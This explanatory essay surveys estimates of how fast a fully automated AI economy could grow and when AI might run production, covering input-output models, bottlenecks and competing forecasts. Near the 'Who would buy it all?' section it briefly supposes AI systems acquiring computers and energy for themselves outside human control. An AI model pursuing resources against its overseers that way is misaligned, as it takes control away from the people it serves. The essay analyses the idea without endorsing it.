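If a company doubles its machinery but can't hire more people, much of the new machinery stands idle. A whole economy has the same problem, since it takes about twenty years to raise a worker. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, as Binder points out, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building far more factories would waste money, because nobody would be available to staff them.

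Robots that could do any job would remove this limit, because factories could make the workers too. Economists describe such an economy with the simple AK model, in which output is the stock of capital (K) multiplied by a constant (A). Twice the capital gives twice the output, however many people there are.

Robin Hanson thinks human-level AI is probably at least a century away, but he expects extremely fast growth once it arrives. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that an economy able to replace nearly all its workers might double every month or so. He gets a similar figure from past jumps in growth. He estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. So farming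 sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 67-fold. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks.

That is a tiny sample, even with the few earlier transitions he counts in the evolution of genes and brains. His claim about factories is more useful because we can compare it with data on what industries buy and own.

### From one good to many

Suppose an economy makes only machines, and uses machines to make them. Let *a* be the number it uses up for each machine it makes, including replacements for worn-out ones. Let *b* be the number it must have installed to make one machine a year. If it adds everything left over to its stock, it grows at the rate

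g = (1 − a) / b

and doubles in ln 2 / g years, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.75, an economy with 750 machines makes 1,000 a year, uses up 500 and adds the other 500. Its growth rate is 500/750, or 0.67 a year, so it doubles in about 1.04 years. If its owners reinvest only half of the surplus and consume the rest, doubling takes about 2.1 years. These numbers are illustrative, but the formula has no term for the number of people or for new inventions, so this economy can keep growing without either.

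Real machines also need electricity, and power stations need a lot of equipment. Suppose that machine factories make 100 tonnes of machinery a year, use up 30 and need 50 installed. On their own, they could add 70 tonnes a year to a stock of 50, a growth rate of 1.4 per year, and double in about six months. But the power stations that supply them use up another 5 tonnes a year and need 40 installed. Together, the two industries have 65 tonnes a year to add to a stock of 90, so they take almost a year to double.

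This may partly explain why Hanson's figure is so short. A factory can turn out goods worth as much as itself within weeks, but much of that value comes from materials and parts that other companies made with their own equipment.

With hundreds of industries, the calculation takes two large tables. Table A lists what each industry uses up from every other industry per unit of output. Table B lists the buildings and equipment that each one must have. If *x* is the list of all the industries' outputs, and they all grow at the same rate *g*, then

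x = Ax + gBx

Everything the industries make either replaces what production has used up or adds to capacity. John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can sustain. Only one mix of industries achieves that rate, because any other mix has too much of something, such as more factories than its electricity supply can run.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed these input-output tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That's impressive, though production methods changed little over those five years.

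### Binder's estimate

Binder applied von Neumann's method to the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses the 398 he could match across the tables. He assumes machines can do all the work but technology otherwise stays the same. The table shows the doubling time in years, calculated from his growth rates, after he adds each complication.

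| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Ores and fuels become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The estimate of about a year still holds under most of these complications, as long as the owners reinvest nearly everything. How much they would reinvest depends on human choices, which can't be calculated from a production table. Binder suggests that competition would push reinvestment up, since after two years a country that saved everything would have about twice the output of one that saved half.

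The answer is similar for other rich countries. Binder used less detailed data for 18 of them, leaving out Britain and Ireland because their figures looked unreliable, and got doubling times from about 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. He couldn't find reliable data for China, which matters more than any of these countries except perhaps the United States.

Binder is a little too relaxed about the cost of replacing workers. His essay says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but in his technical series the same increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. How much computing it would take to replace a worker is also very uncertain. His central figure implies that one server with eight processors could replace more than a hundred workers, but the estimate behind it has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.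 He accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth greatly, though he expects them to fall quickly.

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction would rise from about 5 per cent of output to 20 per cent, and machinery from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. The economy would produce very little food or clothing.

Growth would start slowly, because today's economy has a completely different mix of industries from the one rapid growth needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows the transition industry by industry, assuming that people's consumption never falls below its present level. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the country now makes so little of them relative to what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities would take longest. If owners invested half of output and new capacity took six months to build, the output of utilities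 would double in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With factories running day and night, there would be about 20 million robots by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

The size of the initial investment has a fairly small effect on how soon the economy doubles. In a simplified version of the model, an economy that puts 13 per cent of its income into a self-reproducing robot sector doubles in about five years, and one that puts in 0.1 per cent doubles in about twelve. A sector that starts with 130 times less money needs about seven more doublings to reach the same size, and each takes roughly a year. A country or company could therefore begin with a small project and have a very large one within a decade.

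Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops the assumption that machines would copy present methods exactly. Machines wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. They might also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts thirty years is poor value in an economy that doubles every year. Some older methods would also be better if labour cost almost nothing. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed many more people than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne of steel. Binder estimates that changes like these could allow the economy to double every four to eight months.

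He calls this part a grab bag of effects, and it deserves less confidence. The assumption that offices can be cut is safe, but engineers would have to work out how flimsy each machine could be and still be useful.

All of these figures depend on full automation. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. A reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, seems right to say that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

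### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had made a rougher estimate a year earlier. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, they describe three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, much as in Cotra's example of head cameras and earpieces.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
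3. Machines shrink to a very small scale, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones.

"The Industrial Explosion" suggests that output might rise about tenfold in the first stage. Workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold rise, which is rounded down to ten. The rise would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

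The tenfold estimate looks too high. Much of it comes from raising every firm to the standard of the best, but Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between good and average plants, since the rest comes from factors such as location and pricing. Even with excellent instructions through an earpiece, workers would need more steel and electricity to produce more.

For the second stage, they estimate the initial doubling time of robots in two ways. One starts from official figures for American manufacturing in 2022, which produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, attributing them to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, but it must mean trillions. The whole economy produced about $26 trillion that year, and manufacturing was roughly a tenth of it. Binder's total for private equipment and buildings,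 from the same agency, is about $27 trillion. Since both figures have the same slip, their ratio is unaffected.)

At that rate, manufacturers take about two years (5.4/2.6) to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar then lower this estimate to a year or less, mainly because AI systems could manage factories better and keep them running at night.

Davidson and Hadshar's calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on. In the earlier example, leaving out power stations made the machine factories seem to multiply too fast. Binder's tables include both mines and power stations, and he still gets about a year. But his result is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the approach.

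They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They guess from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. All the doublings would then take less than six years, however many there were, so something would have to stop this pattern.

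They think energy would be the limit. If robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed 100 watts like a human body, there could be about 100 trillion of them. They believed companies had ever made fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so reaching 100 trillion would take about thirty doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar cite fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks, as evidence that very fast doubling is physically possible. But neither animal has to make computer chips, as an automated industry would. They call their work a rough research note, and this argument is the roughest part of it.

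### Payback time is not doubling time

Their other method asks how soon a robot could pay for itself. Binder does a simpler version of the sum:

- A robot costs $30,000.
- It replaces labour that costs $30 an hour and works around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year.
- It therefore does work worth about $263,000 a year.
- 30,000 / 263,000 is 0.114 years, or about six weeks.

Even a robot that worked at a quarter of human speed would pay for itself in about six months, so if robots could do the work, investors would want enormous numbers of them.

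Even if a robot pays for itself in six weeks, the number of robots would not necessarily double that often. Its owner can use the earnings to buy another only if somebody has made one. Making robots takes motors, metal, electricity and factory space, so the industries that supply these have to grow too. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robots make up only 1.4 per cent of output, so the speed of growth depends mostly on the rest of the economy.

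The calculation also uses today's wages, but the price of robots' work would fall as they became common. At $3 an hour, the same robot would take almost 14 months to pay for itself.

Davidson and Hadshar start with a $100,000 robot that does the work of six ordinary labourers earning $40,000 a year each, which gives a payback time of five months. They then lengthen this to one to two years, because the robot's price covers only the use of existing factories, while doubling the number of robots would require building new factories quickly. Finally, they shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's cost. They trust this method less than the one based on manufacturing figures, presumably because the corrections are as large as the final estimate.

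### Tasks that machines can't do

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. Economists have since concentrated on bottlenecks.

The leading version comes from two economists at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks that all have to get done. Their formula for output can be written as

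Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i*, *αᵢ* is how important the task is, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. They set *σ* well below 1, so that even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. They call the scarce tasks "weak links".

The formula lets readers check Binder's claim that output could still grow 20-fold if people had to do one task in 20. Suppose all tasks are equally important and need equal labour at the start. Machines then do 95 per cent of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and people do the rest. The table shows how much larger output could become.

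| | Freed workers stay where they are | Freed workers all move to the last tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No substitution (σ = 0) | no increase | 20-fold |
| A little substitution (σ = 0.2) | 2.1-fold | 42-fold |

So Binder is right if people can change jobs easily, and badly wrong if they can't. An unemployed accountant could probably learn to carry boxes, but might take years to learn to repair a lithography machine. Twenty-fold growth is also just over four doublings, so engineers might have only about four or five years of growth at full speed before the last tasks began to slow it down.

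Jones and Tonetti let workers move between tasks in their model, but growth is still slow because machines take over the remaining tasks only gradually. When they assume that automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches just 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links.

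The economists' history of automation gives good reason to doubt that partial automation will be enough. They estimate that productivity growth since 1950 would have been 87 per cent lower if no further tasks had passed to machines, because better machines are of limited use on a fixed set of tasks. These numbers are shaky because the economists relied on ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks companies had automated in each year, a measurement they call heroic. They also mark the paper as preliminary. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), written a few weeks before the paper's current version, quotes it as suggesting that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

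Other economists have forecast much smaller effects over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 percentage points. These estimates don't contradict Binder, because they aren't about an economy in which machines do everything.

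The most direct reply to Jones and Tonetti is Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger agrees that there will always be weak links, but argues that they stop limiting growth in this way once they are no longer human labour. A shortage of electricity is still a bottleneck, but robots can build power stations. On this view, people disagree about growth almost entirely because they disagree about when robots will be able to do general physical work.

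That diagnosis is mostly right, and Jones and Tonetti's results support it, since growth in their model also explodes once the last weak links are gone. But Bayesian Investor's confidence that this will happen soon rests partly on the claim that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones, and the post gives little evidence for that claim beyond a couple of robot demonstrations.

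More theory has appeared on both sides:

- In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using AI produces data, which makes further automation possible. The economy always becomes fully automated in the end, even when every task is essential. But "in the end" is a mathematical limit, and could be a very long time.
- *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model of innovation in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.
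- *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that machines often struggle with movements people find easy. In its model, people keep some physical jobs if computing power is limited and automating those jobs costs enough. If computing power is unlimited, they keep them only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price.

That last condition is hard to believe, because human bodies are physical objects and already do all these tasks. A very high price is much easier to believe, and it could delay full automation for a long time without making it impossible.

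Bottlenecks also offer less protection than they seem to. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), by the same Stanford economist, argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward the risks. An economy needs nearly every link to work before it can grow faster, but an attacker has to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

### Construction, energy and raw materials

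A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. In the model with one good, if new machines start work *T* years after the economy makes them, the growth rate must satisfy

g = ((1 − a)/b) × e^(−gT)

With the earlier numbers, a delay of one year lengthens the doubling time from 1.04 to 1.6 years, and a delay of two years lengthens it to about 2.05. Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. Machines that were twice as productive would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but would shorten it only to about 1.4 years with a two-year delay.

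Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and since builders commit materials gradually, the average wait is about half the construction time. But most factories take one to two years, and TSMC's chip plant in Arizona took about four years to reach production. If every new chip plant took that long and the economy doubled every year, companies would have to start building plants for an economy 16 times as large as it is now.

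One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chip production could well be the main bottleneck for this reason. Binder replied that chips are such a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs that it could afford to build far ahead of need, though he admitted he hadn't studied the question in detail. This is probably the weakest point in his case for a fast start, because his tables can show that chip plants are affordable but not whether anyone could build so many complicated plants at once.

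Energy constraints would slow growth without stopping it. Binder expects that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. There is plenty of coal, but burning enough to power this growth would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy ran on solar or nuclear power, with factories working day and night, he estimates it would double in about a year and a half instead of eleven months. His solar figure allows for only four hours of battery storage. He agreed with a reader who objected that this was nowhere near enough for a reliable supply, so growth on solar power alone would be slower than he calculated.

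Most metals are less of a problem. Copper is the hardest case he examined in detail. The ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now. An economy ten times as large might need ore with 0.15 per cent, close to the point where extraction becomes vastly more expensive. Engineers could use aluminium instead in most electrical equipment, which would make it somewhat bulkier.

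Energy sets a firmer but more distant limit. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, puts humanity's energy use at around 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 2 × 10^17. Capturing 5 per cent of that sunlight would give 10^16 watts, a thousand times present use. That allows only ten more doublings, which would take about ten years at one a year. Using much more energy than that would overheat the planet, so further growth would have to take place in space.

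### Could governments stop it?

Governments could slow an industrial explosion. Binder doubts they could prevent one for long, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, the profits would be huge, and any country that refused would fall behind. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rivals, including weapons.

Shulman says that legal limits on building have pushed house prices in cities such as New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly, and he expects building to go where governments allow it.

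The house prices also support the opposite conclusion, because those limits have lasted for decades even though people could make money by lifting them. An automated economy also can't yet start just anywhere. As long as advanced chips depend on ASML and TSMC, a few governments could delay everyone else. They would lose that power once other countries could make good enough chips, so regulation would work best early.

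### Who would buy it all?

A second reader of Binder's series asked why people's appetite for goods doesn't limit growth: "who is buying a car every other day?"

People would want the extra goods from the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Another reader pointed out that it is less clear whether people could pay, since many would have lost their wages to robots. Governments could give them money, or the robots' owners could buy more for themselves.

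After that, most of the demand would have to come from people who wanted industrial capacity for its own sake. One reply to the reader suggested arms races, which have no natural upper limit, or attempts to remake the world according to an ideology or religion. The reader reasonably found these oddly specific. Owners of cheap robots won't necessarily want a thousand times as many factories, and a rich, peaceful country might prefer to stop expanding and enjoy what it had.

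But the reader had assumed that people would stay in control. Another reply compared the situation to someone building automated factories on an alien planet, who doesn't need the local animals to buy anything. AI systems trying to get more computers or energy could use the output themselves, so a lack of customers wouldn't slow them down.

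## When do proponents and skeptics expect AI to run production?

Ajeya Cotra thinks AI systems will probably be able to run their own production by 2036. Timothy B. Lee's median is about 2076, and Robin Hanson doesn't expect even human-level AI until around 2150. Many of the other forecasts people quote in this debate are about different events, so a date of 2030 and a date of 2116 may not contradict each other. The events fall roughly into four groups:

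- general AI, which can do most mental work at least as well as people
- automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI
- automation of every job, including physical ones
- self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and multiply itself if everyone died

### Cotra, Lee and Hanson

Cotra (2026) wrote in January in *Self-sufficient AI* that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the machines could probably carry on for centuries.

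She also gave a 2.5 per cent chance that self-sufficient AI would exist by the end of 2026. In the main route she described in Planned Obsolescence, companies would automate AI research in the middle of the year and quickly get systems better than the best human experts. Those systems would then work out how to run industry with the 10,000 or so humanoid robots that companies were making each year. Nothing like this had happened by early October, but she had said it was very unlikely, so we can learn almost nothing about 2036 from its absence.

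In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applied her thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and to AI production. Parity is the point where losing the AI systems would hurt more than losing the people. She thought AI might already be barely adequate at AI research and, if not, would probably get there within a couple of years. Parity in research might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that.

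Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compares his forecasts with hers in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He gives her medians as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production. His own are early 2031 and late 2034, though his second milestone also requires parity in fighting wars.

These dates are hard to reconcile with Cotra's ten-year forecast. Adequacy has to come before parity, so her median for adequacy in production must be earlier than mid-2032, which is six years away at most. Yet in her debate with Lee she gave self-sufficiency a 50 per cent chance within ten years. Perhaps she shortened her timeline between the two forecasts, or considers surviving indefinitely harder than reaching parity.

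In Cotra and Lee, Lee said 20 years was the earliest arrival of self-sufficient AI that sounded plausible. He gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by then and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving. His median estimate was 50 years.

Hanson's estimate is for human-level AI in general and uses a different method. Before 2012 he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he still expected it to take at least a century, and in The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* he names 2150.

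This method has the advantage of relying on people who have seen many AI techniques disappoint. But it assumes steady progress, and the researchers answered before modern language models existed. If they now thought that AI had covered half the distance in the last 20 years, the same calculation would give another 20 years instead of several centuries.

### What forecasters mean by general AI

The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions on when general AI will arrive. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, which only has to do well at conversation, tests and a video game. The median was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also use a robot to assemble a complicated scale model of a Ferrari from the instructions. That takes physical skill, but far less than repairing a mine does.

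Anthropic's 2025 forecast was more aggressive. It expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel prizewinners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance of this at around 6 per cent, but he credits the company with making a prediction that could be proved wrong. The outcome will be known within months.

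The most careful survey of general AI this year comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate. Since June 2025 it has repeatedly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists, about 340 of them at the start, as well as about 60 superforecasters, people who have predicted events unusually well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

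*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth round of forecasts, made in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

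The panel gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, an even chance that it comes before 2050. Together, these imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so quoting only the year 2050 overstates the panel's confidence.

The panel's definition also leaves out electricians, miners and others who work mainly with their hands, so these dates are for something that should come before self-sufficient AI, perhaps long before. Superforecasters have beaten other people at predicting geopolitics over several years, but nobody has shown that the skill carries over to technology several decades ahead.

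### Every task, or every job

AI Impacts asks machine-learning researchers about two similar-sounding events. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, without help, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

These are the dates by which researchers, taken together, gave each event a 50 per cent chance:

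| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2,778 participants in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance of the first event by 2027 and of the second by 2037.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the gap either.

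AI Impacts doesn't know what caused the gap, but differences between the questions could have contributed. Researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate would probably lead someone to give a later date. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Different researchers answered each question, so few if any contradicted themselves.

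Hanson noticed the same disagreement in an earlier survey. He suggested that when people think about something distant and abstract, they trust simple theories and forget messy details. The phrase "every task" is more abstract than "surgeon," which makes people think of details such as blood.

Some researchers may also think there's more to a job than its tasks. For example, a machine could deliver a sermon without anybody accepting it as a priest.

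Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event will reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. In 2016, people who were asked for probabilities tended to give answers that implied later dates.

For judging when AI could run production, the date for occupations has the advantage that participants were thinking about physical jobs when they gave it. But that milestone is too strict, because it includes jobs that production doesn't need, such as priest. The participants also know more about machine learning than about mines or chip factories. Still, the survey shows that in 2023 even most AI specialists didn't expect machines to replace all workers within ten years.

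### The forecasts together

In this table, "parity" has Cotra's meaning, and the dates are medians unless the entry gives a probability.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General AI** | | | |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Better than very good professionals at all non-physical jobs | 80% by 2100; if so, 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
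| AI Impacts | 2023 | Every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Hanson, in AI Impacts | 2019 | Human-level AI | At least a century |
| Hanson, in The Blaze | Undated | AGI | Probably not until 2150 |
| **AI research** | | | |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | January 2026 | Near-full automation | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Cotra, in Redwood Research | Early 2026 | Parity | Early 2030 |
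| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | Parity | Early 2031 |
| **All jobs** | | | |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| **AI production** | | | |
| Cotra, in Redwood Research | Early 2026 | Parity | Mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | Parity, including in war | Late 2034 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by 2036 |
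| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by 2046, 50% by 2076, 10–20% never |

### Where the forty years come from

Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's cognitive abilities than their predicted dates suggest. Before the debate, Lee wrote on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he thought it wouldn't have enough physical bodies.

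Much of the gap comes from disagreement over whether existing robots' hardware is good enough. Cotra suspects that they need only better software, in which case production of suitable robots is already under way. Lee starts counting only when there is a prototype with the abilities of a human body, and he allows 10 to 20 years after that to reach between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. If he is wrong only about the bodies, and the count started in 2026, his estimate would put those robots in place between 2036 and 2046. That is much closer to Cotra's forecast than to his own median of 2076, although he would still worry that the machines lacked the necessary know-how.

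They also disagree about how fast production can grow, and Daniel Kokotajlo is further from Lee than Cotra is. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that companies would automate AI research first and get superintelligence while most people were still doing their jobs as usual. The superintelligence, or its owners, would then build robots to make money and win wars. They would buy or convert car factories, hire millions of people, and use the first robots to build more factories. In *AI 2027*, this takes about a year.

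His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked how much things would be delayed by regulation, lobbying and people's slowness with new technology. "Enormously," he said. "That's why it takes a whole year."

Kokotajlo and his colleagues got that year by looking at how fast countries had transformed their economies in wartime, then guessing that superintelligence could do it about five times faster. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, a 16-fold rise, or one doubling a year. At that rate, going from about 50,000 humanoid robots a year to 100 million, which is 11 doublings, would take 11 years, near the bottom of Lee's range. At five times that rate, it would take a little over two years.

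The argument for "five times" is that the best industrialists build factories much faster than ordinary managers, so people can't be close to any limit. Kokotajlo's example is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. This argument is a decent reason to think a superintelligent manager would be faster than a human one, but a poor guide to how much faster. Even a perfect manager would have to wait for machine tools to arrive and for new processes to start working. Ford, a car company, began building its Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan in April 1941. Despite the full support of a government at war, the factory didn't reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944.

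Demand is less likely to limit robot production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that a robot able to replace a worker at a fraction of the cost would have nearly unlimited demand. The speed at which factories and component suppliers could expand would limit production instead.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says the number of machines that print chips is growing by only about 20 per cent a year, even during an enormous boom. At that rate, the number doubles in just under four years. Unless growth speeds up, or AI systems learn to do much more with each chip, Lee's slower schedule fits chip production better than Kokotajlo's.

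Cotra and Lee also disagree about how quickly very capable AI could invent new methods. Cotra expects that automating AI research would produce systems that can learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking, from far less data than today's systems need. In her view, running production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. Lee thinks even very capable AI could take decades to invent new methods, as with the biological machines.

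Cotra's median dates for parity in research and parity in production are about two and a half years apart, and Greenblatt's are almost four years apart. Greenblatt warns that such differences overstate how long he'd expect the second step to take. For example, if each step is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, independently of the other, the median time to finish the first step is two years. But the median time to finish both is ten years, because there's a good chance that at least one of them takes nine. Subtracting the medians gives eight years for a second step that usually takes one or two. So once AI reaches parity in research, both of them may expect production to follow sooner than the table implies.

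The step could be slow. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that training on human data makes it easier to improve AI up to the human level than beyond it. He separates the arrival of AGI from the arrival of an AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year if given labs and factories. Cotra's position requires something closer to the second kind of AI.

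On the robot route, Cotra's forecast requires three things within ten years: good enough robot bodies, fast growth in production, and AI that quickly learns unfamiliar physical work. For an even chance of all three, each must be about 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). That is a lot of confidence to have in each step, though it isn't absurd, since very capable AI would help with robot bodies and production, and she thinks biological machines might provide another route. Lee's forecast seems too late in one respect, since it leaves little room for AI systems that are much better engineers than people, even though he wouldn't be surprised to see AI with the necessary mental abilities by 2036.

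### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will transform the economy over decades rather than years. They published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025 and write a newsletter of the same name. They see several separate delays between a better AI model and a changed economy. Companies have to turn the model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around them. They expect the slowest change in work where mistakes are dangerous. They don't give a date for machines running production, but if they are right, it is unlikely by 2036.

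Electricity is the usual precedent. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in American industry until 1920. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for a big electric motor. The large gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and redesigned the building.

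Cotra doubts that the AI industry would be so slow. In a note to her January post, she says regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by no more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. Her reasons are that AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, don't mainly sell a heavily regulated consumer product, and could buy suppliers that were too slow.

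This is convincing for AI research and chip design, but less so for copper mines and electricity companies, which are heavily regulated in many countries and can't all be for sale. The electricity precedent, though, is about people having to learn something new. A capable robot would arrive already able to do the job, which would remove one of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but someone would still have to make the robot.

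### Why success with software says little about factories

Much of the recent move towards earlier dates comes from AI's progress in programming. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15 per cent to a little under 30, largely because AI systems were completing huge software projects.

He also explains that programming is a special case because, if a program is easy to check, an AI system can write a set of tests and then keep changing the program until it passes them. It can make many mistakes along the way, because the tests will catch them. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that by March 2026 publicly available models could succeed half the time at easily checked software projects that would take a person between a month and several years and need few new ideas. On METR's standard set of tasks, which are harder to check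 and improve step by step, the equivalent length was about 20 times shorter. He had expected it to be only four times shorter.

So even within software, being able to check the work easily makes a big difference, and physical work is usually much harder to check. It takes a fraction of a second to find out whether a program runs, but it may take years to find out whether a bearing lasts. A programmer can also undo a bad change, whereas a robot that drops a lithography mirror can't undo the damage. Simulations help, but only with what engineers knew to simulate.

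Wiblin adds that METR's results can mislead even about office work. METR's rule of thumb is that an AI system that succeeds at half of a group of tasks will always succeed at about a third, sometimes succeed at another third, and never succeed at the rest. Trying again helps only with the middle third. A company that replaced all its staff with the system would have nobody to do the tasks the system always fails.

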